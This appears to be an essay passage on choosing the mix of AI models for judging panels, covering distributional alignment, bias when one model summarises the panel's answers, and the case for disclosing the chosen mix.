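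A judge's appointing president is a rough guide to the judge's values, but AI panels have no equivalent. One method uses "community" models to represent different parts of the population and has another model combine their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. It proposes starting instead from data on how people's values are distributed on each question. That makes the proportions less arbitrary, but someone must still choose whom to survey and what to ask.

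Combining the answers can introduce its own bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. A well-chosen mix of models could therefore still produce a one-sided report if a single model writes it.

The best reply to these doubts is that a panel without a deliberate mix also reflects somebody's choice of values. If a designer uses one model for every seat, the model's developer has chosen the values, and the people whose cases the panel judges may never learn what they are. If the designer chooses a mix and discloses it, those people can at least dispute the choice. The designer can also rerun the cases with other defensible mixes and report which verdicts change.
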